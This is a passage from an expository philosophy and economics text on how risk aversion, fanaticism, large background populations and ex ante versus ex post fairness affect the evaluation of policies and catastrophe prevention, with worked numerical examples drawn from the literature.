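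The usual objection starts from the sure-thing principle, which these preferences violate. Suppose c yields 14 and an expert offers to tell the government, for free, whether c will occur. The government now prefers Bold. If it learned that c will not occur, a and b would be equally likely. Cautious would then be worth 6 and Bold 0.5² × 14 = 3.5, so the government would switch to Cautious. If it learned that c will occur, the choice wouldn't matter. Listening to the expert therefore amounts to choosing Cautious, which is now worth 11.12, while Bold is worth 11.34. The government would give up to 0.22 units to remain ignorant. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) counts regret and this negative value of information among the drawbacks of such theories.

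A defender can reply that the government should commit to Bold and ignore the news. That avoids the loss, but officials may then have to carry out a policy they consider much worse than the alternative.

Another difficulty is that the method can judge several decisions differently together than apart, a point Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* takes from the philosopher Ray Briggs. Suppose a project has an even chance of losing 1 unit or gaining 2.5. With r(p) = p², it is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3.5 = −0.125, so the government rejects it. But two independent projects of this kind are together worth −2 + 0.75² × 3.5 + 0.25² × 3.5 = 0.19, so the government would accept the pair. If each project belongs to a different ministry and each decides alone, neither goes ahead. Expected value avoids this problem because the pair's expected value is the sum of the two projects' expected values.

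### Risk aversion and human extinction

A risk-averse person may have less reason than others to prevent extinction, because extinction may not be the worst case, as Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. A long future could contain vast misery as well as vast happiness, and most efforts to prevent extinction make both more likely, even if they add less to the chance of misery. Pettigrew's *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* argues that a risk-averse rule recommends hastening extinction, given the same probabilities and values that lead expected-value maximisers to protect humanity.

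Suppose a long happy future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a long miserable future −100, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. A programme lowers the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points, adding 6 points to the happy future and 4 to the miserable one. This raises expected value from 20 to 22. But with the risk function r(p) = p², it lowers risk-weighted value from −20 to −21.1, while a programme with the opposite effects on the probabilities would raise it to −17.9.

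The result depends on scenarios that the programme doesn't affect. Suppose the starting probabilities are instead 70 percent for the happy future, 20 for extinction and 10 for the miserable one. The same programme, with the same 6 and 4 points, raises the risk-weighted value from 30 to 31.7. Two people with the same attitude to risk and the same beliefs about what the programme would change can therefore disagree about whether to fund it.

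Pettigrew also argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. One argument for this premise is that many attitudes to risk are reasonable, so anyone who acts for others should consider the attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Critics doubt that other people's attitudes to risk, as distinct from their well-being, should guide such decisions. They also object that the argument works badly for future people. Large policies change who will be born, so most people who live in a miserable future could not complain that a more cautious policy would have been better for them, because under that policy they would never have existed.

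Even someone who accepts the premise has better options than extinction. In the first version of the example, shifting 5 percentage points of probability from misery to happiness raises the risk-weighted value from −20 to −7.5, far more than making extinction 10 percentage points more likely does. This kind of risk aversion mainly supports work to make the future better if humanity survives. The argument also assumes that only consequences matter, so it has no force for people who think that ending humanity would be wrong even if doing so had the best prospects. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the consequentialism or the theory of value behind the argument, and takes no position on which conclusion to draw.

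### The wish to make a difference

Some cautious people worry less about how the world turns out than about whether their own efforts will achieve anything. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this difference-making risk aversion. They define the difference a person makes as how much better the outcome is than if that person had done nothing. Someone with this attitude prefers a guaranteed difference to an uncertain one with the same average.

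One of their examples is a donor choosing between two health charities for a $1,000 donation. The donor thinks that one is slightly better in expectation, but that each has a 50 percent chance of doing no good. Splitting the money might cut the chance of achieving nothing from 50 to 25 percent, so the donor splits it. Another donor believes that preventing human extinction is the best use of money in expectation, but gives to global health instead because the chance that $1,000 will prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion.

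Both donors may describe themselves as risk-averse, but they are averse to risk in their own contributions. Aversion to risk in the state of the world wouldn't justify either choice in the same way. It could even favour the extinction work, though as Pettigrew's argument shows, it can also count against that work.

Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show why the distinction matters. The numbers below measure how good the world is, and x is a small bonus.

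| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

Option A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B might make none. If the bonus is small enough, a person who is averse to risk in their own difference chooses A. For instance, if they value a difference at its square root, they prefer A for every x below 20. (The paper gives the limit as 2.5, which appears to be a slip.)

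But A leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal probability, while B leaves it at 10 or 20 + x with equal probability, so B is better for the world. This follows from the principle of stochastic dominance, by which an option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. Buchak's method satisfies this principle, but difference-making risk aversion violates it because its ranking of options depends on whether the good results come in the scenarios where the world would have been worse anyway.

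It also makes the choice depend on the baseline. Suppose that doing nothing led to 0 on heads and 10 on tails, which gives the world the same prospects as before. A would then make a difference of 20 on heads and 0 on tails, and B a difference of 10 on heads and 10 + x on tails, so the same person would choose B. A government is always doing something, so it may not be obvious what "doing nothing" means in its case.

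When several people are each risk averse about their own contribution, they can defeat their own purposes. In another example from the paper, two people, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, say equivalent to losing 0.1 lives. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both people choose one, exactly one of the two projects will succeed. Each prefers a certain 1.9 to a gamble on four or zero, so both choose safe projects and together achieve 3.8. If both had chosen risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain. Funders of AI safety could make the same mistake if they all avoided research that is useful only under one view of how AI will develop, even though such projects would together cover every view.

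People who care only about the good of the world can also fail to coordinate, for example because they have false beliefs about what others will do. Greaves and colleagues reply that the beliefs are then at fault, whereas Rio and Renzo know all the relevant facts and go wrong only because of what they want. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. The problem would disappear if Rio and Renzo were averse to risk in what they achieve *together*. But it's hard to see why the group should include only the two of them, and including everyone would lead back towards caring about the world as a whole.

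Aversion to unknown probabilities leads to a similar result. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Suppose one person bets on black and another on red, and each can choose either urn. A winning bet on the known urn saves ten lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn saves slightly more. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, and they will save more lives than if both choose the known one. But each may avoid the unknown urn because their own chance of winning is unclear.

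Greaves and colleagues argue that a preference for making a difference oneself can't express pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. They don't claim that the preference is wrong. A donor might defend it as part of trying to live a meaningful life, but that defence is weak if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent.

An assessor can still add up expected differences, as in the calculation of a scenario's contribution. In the coin toss, A's expected difference is 10 and B's is 10 + x/2, so B ranks higher, as it does by expected value. The problem arises when the assessor subtracts a baseline before applying risk aversion. An assessor who wants to be risk-averse about the world must use the full outcomes, because a table of differences shows a zero for scenario c whether it yields 14 or 0, and the choice between Bold and Cautious depends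 on which it is.

### Unaffected parts of the world

An unaffected *part* of the world is different from an unaffected scenario. A policy doesn't affect ancient Egypt or distant galaxies, but they are part of the world even in the scenarios where the policy matters most. If the value of the world is the sum of the values of its parts, and the assessor maximises expected value, then unaffected parts and unaffected scenarios both cancel out when policies are compared. Under other methods, one may cancel out but not the other.

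Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence holds that adding the same fixed value to every possible outcome of two options never changes their ranking. Buchak's method satisfies this principle in the Bold and Cautious example, since 1,000 extra units in every scenario would raise both scores by 1,000, but it violates the sure-thing principle there. Someone who maximises the expected square root of the number of happy lives obeys the sure-thing principle but violates Background Independence. They prefer 40 happy lives for certain (6.3) to an even chance of 100 or none (5). If another 1,000 happy people had lived in ancient Egypt, they would instead prefer the gamble, by 32.39 to 32.25.

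Philosophers have long used such cases to argue against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so prospective parents might have to research ancient Egypt to decide whether to have one.

Wilkinson uses a similar objection to defend fanaticism, the claim that for any certain benefit and any tiny probability, some prize is so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. Much of the case for spending on very small reductions in extinction risk relies on something like this claim. If fanaticism is false, some risky option is no better than a safe one, however large the prize. Wilkinson shows that some kinds of uncertainty about ancient Egypt would still make the risky option better, by stochastic dominance alone.

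The proof compares how each option affects the chance that the world's total value reaches a given level. The safe option helps only if the background value falls short of that level by no more than the small certain benefit. The risky option rarely succeeds, but when it does, it helps even if the background value falls far short. If the background value is spread widely enough, such small shortfalls are so rare that the risky option gives a better chance of reaching any given level. A Cauchy distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, can have this effect. If the prize has a one in a thousand chance, it is enough that the middle half of the distribution extends at least a thousand times the certain benefit to either side of the centre.

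Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore let their choices depend on how uncertain they are about Egypt. Wilkinson's Indology argument makes this look worse. Suppose the uncertainty is instead about the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about, and that years of research could remove it. Background Independence implies that the risky option would then be no better than the safe one, whatever the research revealed. But until someone does the research, the risky option is better, so the opponent of fanaticism must favour it even though they are certain that the research would change their mind.

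### Russell's reply

Russell objects that the general principles behind such arguments lead to contradictions. One is separability, the principle that adding the same prospect in a distant galaxy to two options never changes their ranking. Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters, and consider a lottery, W, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. W creates 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first toss and 4 if on the second, doubling with each further toss without limit. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but every prize is one life smaller. W is plainly better than either, so separability implies that having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there.

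Russell then uses one extra coin flip to link X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates a single life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the two copies of W would have to be better than themselves, which is impossible.

The Indology argument relies on a different principle, that one option is no better than another now if it would be no better whatever one learned. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is *false*. If fanaticism is true, some lotteries are better than any of their possible prizes. Of two independent lotteries of this kind, the one with slightly larger prizes is better, yet whatever prize it yields will be worse than the other lottery, still unplayed. So the fanatic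 also has to make judgements that they know they would abandon if they learned more.

Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Weaker versions of the same principles support it, and every consistent position has strange implications. One can hold that value has an upper limit, that events in distant galaxies matter to local choices, or that many options can't be compared.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies by restricting separability to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. The trick with the extra coin then fails, because it depends on a correlation between what happens here and what happens far away. But what happened in ancient Egypt is independent of most present choices, so the restricted principle still supports fanaticism. As a separate justification, Wilkinson argues that each possible history of Egypt presents the same pair of options,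 shifted up or down by a constant, so nothing relevant distinguishes the histories.

Combined with stochastic dominance, the restricted principle supports fanaticism and nearly every other ranking that expected value gives, which leaves almost no room for risk aversion about the world. Followers of Buchak would have to reject the principle and accept that uncertainty about remote events can affect what they should do.

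In practice, uncertainty about the rest of the world may bring a risk-averse government's choices closer to those that maximize expected value. Suppose the rest of the world is worth anything from 0 to 1,000 units, with every value equally likely and independent of the policy. If the government applies r(p) = p² to the total, it now prefers Bold to Cautious by about 0.19 whether c yields 14 or 0, close to Bold's lead of 0.2 in expected value. When the background varies this much, the policy has little effect on the overall spread. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that real uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe is wide enough to make many long shots better by stochastic dominance, including some with a one in a billion chance of success. A risk-averse government that ignored the rest of the universe would reach different conclusions, so it would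 have to justify doing so.

### Large background populations

A large background can bring other methods closer to simple addition for reasons besides uncertainty. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) study theories on which the value of a world is not a sum of values contributed by each individual. They prove that many such theories come to agree with additive ones when there are enough individuals whom the choice doesn't affect.

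Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being, is the simplest case. Suppose a very large background population of size Z has an average well-being of c. Adding n people with well-being w changes the overall average by roughly n × (w − c) ÷ Z. This effect is proportional to the number of people added, and each new person raises the average if their well-being is above c and lowers it if below. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks these additions the same way as a theory that adds up everyone's well-being after subtracting c from each. Several theories that give weight to inequality likewise resemble prioritarianism when the background population is large.

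The size of the background population can greatly change the value of preventing extinction. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) compare saving a future population of 100 million billion people, each with a well-being of 2, with raising the well-being of 10 billion present people from 1 to 1.5. The background population has an average well-being of 0.

| Background population | Value of saving the future population, as a multiple of the value of helping present people |
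|---|---|
| None | about 2 |
| 10 trillion | about 4,000 |
| 100 billion billion | about 40 million |

The last figure is almost the same as in the corresponding additive theory. Under average utilitarianism without a background population, the future population matters for little more than a modest rise in the average. Adding a background population makes present people such a small part of the whole that helping them barely changes the average, while the future population can still change it.

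The real background is probably large. If we conservatively assume that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct, and that a tenth of them die each year, about 660 million billion have lived. Even if each animal counts only in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and all of these mammals resemble mice, they are equivalent to about 23 trillion humans.

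An average utilitarian could avoid these results by counting only the individuals whom present actions might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It also means that two people with the same theory and information, but living at different times, would count different populations. They could then end up with an outcome that both consider worse than one they could have had.

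Even when the background population is very large, the assessor can't ignore it, because its average well-being determines whether extra people make the world better or worse. If past animals mostly had lives slightly worse than nothing, average utilitarianism strongly favours preventing extinction. If the universe is full of civilisations happier than humanity will ever be, average utilitarianism opposes adding future people just as strongly. Tarsney and Thomas consider both kinds of background possible.

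## Fair outcomes or fair prospects

In the North and South example, adding up everyone's well-being ranks Policy X above Policy Y, no matter who is struck in scenario 2. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to leave no reasonable alternative to adding up well-being this way. Anyone who wants an assessment to reflect fairness has to reject one of the theorem's premises, and which one they reject largely determines whether unaffected scenarios count.

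### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Its first premise is that what is good for each person obeys expected utility theory. This means an assessor can give every outcome a number, called its utility for that person, so that a prospect with a higher expected utility is always better for the person. The next premise applies the same theory to what is better overall. The last premise, ex ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

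From these premises Harsanyi derived that the overall value of a prospect p is a weighted sum of its utilities for the n people concerned:

W(p) = a₁ × U₁(p) + a₂ × U₂(p) + … + aₙ × Uₙ(p) + b

The weights a₁ to aₙ are positive, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Their example is about two people sharing fruit, but the reasoning works equally well for two regions. Suppose that in one prospect a coin toss decides whether both regions are safe or neither is, and in another it decides which one is safe. Each region has an even chance of safety either way, so ex ante Pareto makes the two prospects equally good. Since overall value also obeys expected utility theory,

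½ × V(both safe) + ½ × V(neither safe) = ½ × V(only North safe) + ½ × V(only South safe)

If we set the value of neither region being safe at 0, the value of saving both is the value of saving North plus the value of saving South. The equation also implies that it doesn't matter whether the two regions' misfortunes coincide, which many people dispute.

The theorem allows unequal weights, so impartiality between people is an extra assumption. The utilities also need not measure well-being. As Mongin and Pivato explain, the economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities come from attitudes to gambles. If an even chance of a well-being of 1 or 0 is only as good for someone as a certain 0.25, that person's utility could be the square root of well-being. The North and South example avoids this by stipulating that an even chance of 1 or 0 is exactly as good for a region's people as a certain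 0.5. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is then total well-being, and X ranks higher.

### Diamond's objection

Diamond rejected the premise that overall judgements must obey expected utility theory. Diamond's original example has two people, A and B, instead of the regions. The options tie on total well-being, so Harsanyi has to be indifferent between them. Diamond preferred the option where either person might do well, because it gives B "a fair shake".

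Giving extra weight to the worse off within each scenario doesn't help. Anyone who treats A and B alike thinks that an outcome where only A does well is exactly as good as one where only B does. The two options are then equally good in each scenario, so their expected values are equal. In an example from the decision theorist Mark Machina, a mother has one present and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose either child herself, but under expected utility theory a coin toss between two outcomes can't be better than both of them.

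Harsanyi replied that A and B have already taken part in a "great lottery of life", in which each could have been born in the other's position. He concluded that, given that lottery, another one adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato answer that lotteries over who someone is may require different principles from lotteries over what happens. Harsanyi's reply also wrongly implies that a lottery rigged in A's favour is as fair as an honest one.

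### The ranking reverses

A prioritarian can give extra weight to the worse off by adding up the square roots of people's well-being. Raising someone from 0 to 0.25 then counts as much as raising someone else from 0.25 to 1. In scenario 1 alone, X scores √1 + √0 = 1 and Y scores √0 + √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so X is still better.

Ex post evaluation applies the square roots within each scenario and then averages across scenarios. Both policies score 1 in scenario 2, so X scores 1 overall and Y scores ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 1 = 0.97. Scenario 2 cancels out of the comparison, as it did when the assessor added up plain well-being.

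Ex ante evaluation takes the square root of each region's expected well-being, so X scores √1 + √0 = 1 and Y scores √0.5 + √0.45 = 1.38. The ranking reverses because catastrophe strikes South in scenario 2 anyway, so South has no chance of a good outcome under X.

Other versions of scenario 2 give different results, even though the choice of policy never changes anything in it.

| Who is struck in scenario 2 | X, ex post | Y, ex post | X, ex ante | Y, ex ante |
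|---|---|---|---|---|
| South only | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.38 |
| North only | 1 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 0.97 |
| Both (extinction) | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.68 |

X leads by the same small margin in every row if we judge the fairness of outcomes (ex post). If we instead judge the fairness of prospects (ex ante), X leads by a wide margin when scenario 2 strikes North, because saving North in scenario 1 then gives each region an even chance.

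Even an unlikely scenario 2 can reverse the ranking. In the version where it strikes only South, Y moves ahead ex ante once the probability of scenario 2 exceeds about 0.3 percent. The square root rises very steeply just above zero, so a tiny chance of safety is far more valuable than none. With a gentler function, w ÷ (1 + w), where w is a region's expected well-being, the threshold is 3.7 percent. An ex ante assessor may therefore need to know the probabilities of unlikely scenarios that no policy affects.

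When scenario 2 is extinction for everyone, the policies rank the same as in scenario 1 alone. The chance of extinction reduces every region's expected well-being by the same proportion, and with square roots this reduces every policy's score by the same proportion too. Other functions can change the ranking. Suppose that Policy E divides the defence in scenario 1 and leaves both regions at 0.45. If we score each region as w ÷ (1 + w), where w is its expected well-being, E beats X in scenario 1 alone, by 0.62 to 0.5. But X moves ahead if the chance of extinction exceeds 78 percent. Everyone's prospects are then so poor that gains count almost equally for everyone, so X scores higher because its total expected well-being is higher.

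An ex ante assessor also can't assume that a scenario is irrelevant just because policy doesn't affect it and everyone fares equally well in it. With square roots, E scores higher than X in scenario 1, by 1.34 to 1. If we add an equally likely scenario in which both regions are safe whatever the government does, X scores higher, by 1.707 to 1.703, because South's prospects under X are no longer so bad.

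### The case for judging prospects

Unlike ex ante evaluation, ex post evaluation can violate ex ante Pareto by choosing an option that gives everyone worse prospects. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81. The alternative is a coin toss for 25 and 64. Both people have better prospects in the first lottery, with an expected 45 each against 44.5. But an ex post assessor who ranks outcomes by the sum of square roots chooses the second, because its sum is 5 + 8 = 13 whichever way the coin lands, against 3 + 9 = 12 in the first.

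Ex ante Pareto doesn't settle the choice between X and Y, because North's prospects are better under X and South's are better under Y. The case for Y here rests on fair chances. An ex ante assessor would rather draw lots between the two policies than choose either outright. With square roots and scenario 1 alone, the best lottery gives Y a 47 percent chance. Adding scenario 2, in which South is struck, raises this to 95 percent, because North is already safe in half of the possible futures and so has a weaker claim to a chance in the other half.

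Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, draws a similar distinction about how governments treat people. A government that doesn't know which of two treatments works better may randomly assign each to part of the population. This is equal treatment ex ante, since everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but unequal treatment ex post. Manski finds that democracies usually insist on equal treatment ex post. For example, Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax, rather than having equal chances of a low bill. But Americans have also accepted random tax audits, jury service, the Vietnam draft lottery and randomised medical trials. Manski's examples concern treatment rather than well-being, so they don't settle the choice between X and Y, but they suggest that people place some value on equal chances even when the results are unequal.

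Ex ante agreement counts for less when people agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose that under a policy, A gains 20 units and B loses 10 in one scenario, and the reverse happens in another. If A thinks the first scenario has a 60 percent chance and B thinks the same of the second, each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 units. Both support the policy, but they can't both be right about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato call this spurious unanimity. They also report that Harsanyi's premises are generally inconsistent with one another when people differ in both their values and the probabilities they assign, as people who argue about AI often do.

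Shared probabilities don't guarantee that agreement is well founded either. In another of their examples, three scenarios have probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 percent, and an option succeeds in the first and third. One person privately learns that the third scenario is false, and another privately learns that the first is false. Each gives the option a 96 percent chance of success, so both favour it. An observer who combined their information would know that the second scenario is true and that the option will fail.

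According to *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, the principle may not be fully defined, because whether a lottery is good for someone can depend on how the assessor identifies that person. A lottery can give Ann an even chance of winning but give "whoever loses" no chance, even though Ann may be that person. The paper favours a reading on which, roughly, a policy has to offer better prospects under every suitable way of identifying people. That reading makes the principle harder to use against a concern for those who end up badly off.

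### The case for judging outcomes

X is better than Y in scenario 1 and equally good in scenario 2 by the assessor's square-root weights, but ex ante evaluation ranks Y above X. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option at least as good as another in every scenario is at least as good overall. Dominance is weaker than the sure-thing principle. Buchak's cautious government, for example, violates the sure-thing principle but satisfies dominance.

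In the North and South example, X is strictly better in only one scenario, but the conflict can be sharper. Mongin and Pivato describe a choice between giving A 3 units and B 1 for certain, and tossing a coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets nothing. The coin gives each an expected 2 units, so an ex ante assessor who adds the square roots of their expected amounts prefers it by 2.83 to 2.73. But whichever way the coin lands, the square roots of what they actually get add up to only 2, so the assessor has chosen an option that is certain to turn out worse by the same standard.

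Fleurbaey makes the same point with an example in which climate change will either benefit the far north and far south while harming the tropics, or do the opposite. In both cases, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse than it would have been otherwise, but nobody's expected well-being falls. An ex ante assessor would therefore have to call climate change harmless while knowing that it will be a disaster.

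Ex ante assessors can also expect to regret their choices. A government that chose Y would switch to X if it learned that scenario 1 was the real one. Machina's mother faces a similar problem, since after tossing the coin she seems to have as much reason to toss it again as she had to toss it the first time. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that she should work out the children's prospects at one relevant time and stick to the result. The losing child has had a fair chance, and a second toss would take the present away from the winner.

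This reply makes ex ante evaluation consistent over time, but somebody has to choose when to assess people's prospects. If the government assesses them before anyone knows which scenario is real, it ought to choose Y. If it assesses them only after learning that scenario 1 is real, it ought to choose X. If it assesses them before Harsanyi's lottery of life, everyone's prospects are equal and only the total matters. The reply also does not resolve the violation of dominance.

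The most developed argument against ex ante Pareto comes from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them, and she can produce only one of two medicines. One leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment, which is worth 0.8 to each. The other gives one child excellent vision, worth 1, and leaves the other severely impaired at 0.65, with an even chance of either result. Each child's expected well-being is 0.825 with the second medicine, so ex ante Pareto recommends it. But Teresa cares enough about the worse off that she would choose the first if she knew who would lose. (Square-root weights would be slightly too mild for this.)

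Teresa could try to justify the second medicine by telling each child that a guardian with her information would have chosen it for that child's sake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that an ideal guardian would know what was really in the child's interest. If Adam and Bill had fully informed guardians, one would object to the second medicine, and Teresa would side with that guardian. She doesn't know which guardian would object, but she knows that she would give both children the first medicine in either case, so she should give it to them now.

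They extend the argument to medicines that differ in only one scenario. Suppose the second medicine has the unequal result in one scenario and leaves both children at 0.8 in the other. With full information, Teresa would either prefer the first medicine or be indifferent. So she can be sure of not making a choice she would reject with full information only if she chooses the first. X and Y have the same structure. A government that judges scenarios with square-root weights knows that it might regret Y but could never regret X.

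The argument applies only if full information could never favour the other option. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would sometimes choose the risky medicine if she knew the result, so the argument would give her no reason to refuse it. It also doesn't apply when everyone shares the same luck. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it does bear on public health. In 2009, an American task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harm to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefit. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that this isn't decisive, since screening would help women who would otherwise be among the worst off. But they accept that a doctor acting for a particular patient shouldn't recommend something that is bad for that patient in expectation.

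Someone who believes in fair chances can accept the full-information argument and still choose Y. If it matters that people had a chance, a fully informed assessor would take that into account. "South was struck but could have been safe" is a different outcome from "South was struck and never had a chance". Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this possibility without endorsing it. They point out that some philosophers value lotteries only because they prevent favouritism, in which case a decision-maker known to be impartial does not need one.

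Suppose, for example, that each region's final score depends nine tenths on what happens to it and one tenth on its prospects. X still scores 1 in both scenarios. Under Y, the regions' scores are 0.05 and 0.855 in scenario 1, and 0.95 and 0.045 in scenario 2. Their square roots add up to 1.15 in scenario 1 and 1.19 in scenario 2, so Y is better in each scenario and choosing it no longer violates dominance. But the choice of policy now affects scenario 2, because it determines whether South had a chance. On this view, an assessor can leave out a scenario only if the policies give people the same chances as well as the same results.

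Ex post evaluation has a further problem, which Mongin and Pivato attribute to the philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse: an outcome treated as final may turn out to be another gamble. Suppose one policy gives both regions 0.5 and another gives them 1 and 0.1. The sums of square roots are 1.41 and 1.32, so the first policy is better. But if each 0.5 stands for an even chance of 1 or 0, the first policy scores 1 ex post, and the second is better. Stipulating that scenarios are complete avoids this problem in theory, but real analyses have to stop adding detail at some point, and where they stop can change the ranking.

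### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey looks for a method that satisfies dominance and gives priority to the worse off but doesn't overrule people unnecessarily. The square-root version of ex post evaluation can overrule them unnecessarily. Suppose both regions can have 0.5 for certain, or take a gamble that gives both of them 1 or both of them 0.1 with equal probability. The gamble is better for each region in expectation, at 0.55, but it scores 1.32 against 1.41 for the safe option, so the ex post assessor rejects it. Concern for the worse off was supposed to justify the square roots, but neither region can end up worse off than the other in this example.

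Fleurbaey's solution uses the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome. This is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. With square roots and two equal regions it is

e = ((√north + √south) ÷ 2)²

If one region has 1 and the other 0, the equivalent, e, is 0.25, because √0.25 + √0.25 = √1 + √0. The assessor calculates e for each scenario and ranks policies by the expected value of e.

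| | e in scenario 1 | e in scenario 2 | Expected e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Policy Y | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.2375 |

X ranks higher, and scenario 2 cancels out of the comparison. In the shared gamble, e is the level both regions have, so the gamble scores 0.55 and the safe option 0.5. The assessor now accepts the gamble, which everyone would prefer.

Fleurbaey proves that only this kind of method satisfies dominance and two limited versions of the Pareto principle, one for outcomes without risk and one for risks that everyone shares equally. The proof replaces the distribution in each scenario with its equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, this leaves the policy as good as before, apart from a technicality about ties. Everyone now faces the same risk, so the assessor can rank policies by the expected well-being that everyone shares.

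The method gives up ex ante Pareto when a risk does create inequality. In the example with two coin tosses, it scores the lottery for 25 and 64 at 42.25 and the lottery for 9 and 81 at 36, so it ranks the first higher even though the second gives both people better prospects. It also gives no weight to fair chances, unless the well-being scores already include them.

A more practical drawback is that the assessor has to know the well-being of people the policy doesn't affect, although unaffected scenarios still cancel out. Suppose North can have 0.45 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0, and South's well-being is the same whatever North does. If South is at 0, the expected equivalent is 0.1125 for the safe option and 0.125 for the gamble, so North should gamble. If South is at 1, the figures are 0.70 and 0.625, so North should play safe.

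South could just as well be a past generation, so the objection about ancient Egypt applies here too. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2013) shows that, within this class of methods, if the dead must not affect the assessment, the assessor must be a utilitarian or use a special multiplicative formula. Plain ex post prioritarianism avoids the problem because it adds up a separate score for each person, but it rejects shared gambles that everyone would prefer.

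The choice of method can also change how much a society should spend on preventing catastrophes. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) develops a related approach. It can justify spending more than utilitarianism would if the catastrophe would leave its victims worse off than the present generation, and less if the victims would still be better off. If economic growth makes later generations very rich, priority for the worse off may count against asking poorer people today to pay for protecting them.

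### What to give up

Fleurbaey and Zuber, in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (2025), extend the problem to policies that affect who will exist and what those people will want. No ranking of such policies can simultaneously meet even minimal requirements of fairness, rational overall judgement and respect for people's own preferences about risk. They propose three ways around this, each giving up something different.

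One option is to give up ex ante Pareto and rank policies by the expected utility of the equally distributed equivalent. This method leaves the assessor to decide how cautious to be about that equivalent. Another option is to stop requiring overall judgements to obey expected utility theory. The assessor replaces each person's prospect with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed level that would be just as good for that person, and judges how those levels are distributed. This is a form of ex ante evaluation, so it can rank Y above X because of what happens in scenario 2.

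The remaining option is to let people's attitudes to risk determine how to compare their well-being, even when there is no risk. Suppose that, contrary to the earlier stipulation, everyone considers an even chance of 1 or 0 only as good as a certain 0.25. Under Y, North's prospect is then worth 0.25 and South's 0.225. The square roots of these figures add up to 0.97, the same total as in ex post evaluation, so X wins on both methods. The reversal therefore depends on the assessor being more averse to inequality than people are to risk in their own lives. If the assessor is more averse to inequality and uses fourth roots instead of square roots, Y leads again ex ante, by 1.40 to 1.

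This removes the conflict but ties justice to people's attitudes to risk, which seem to have little to do with it. If people were neutral about risk, the assessor would have to ignore inequality. This approach still has the same result as giving up ex ante Pareto for the question of what to leave out, because overall value is an expected utility either way and scenario 2 drops out of the sum. The assessor has to keep scenario 2 only if they give up expected utility for overall judgements.

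Mixing ex ante and ex post scores doesn't prevent violations of dominance. In the North and South example, giving the ex ante score a weight of just over 6 percent is enough to put Y ahead. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, say that such mixtures typically combine the faults of both methods. They try instead to count people's missed chances as part of the final outcome, as in the example where prospects made up a tenth of each region's score. This allows more methods, but an assessor who wants priority for the worse off still has to accept irrational overall judgements, overrule people's preferences, or let the welfare of unaffected people influence the ranking.

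### When nobody knows the probabilities

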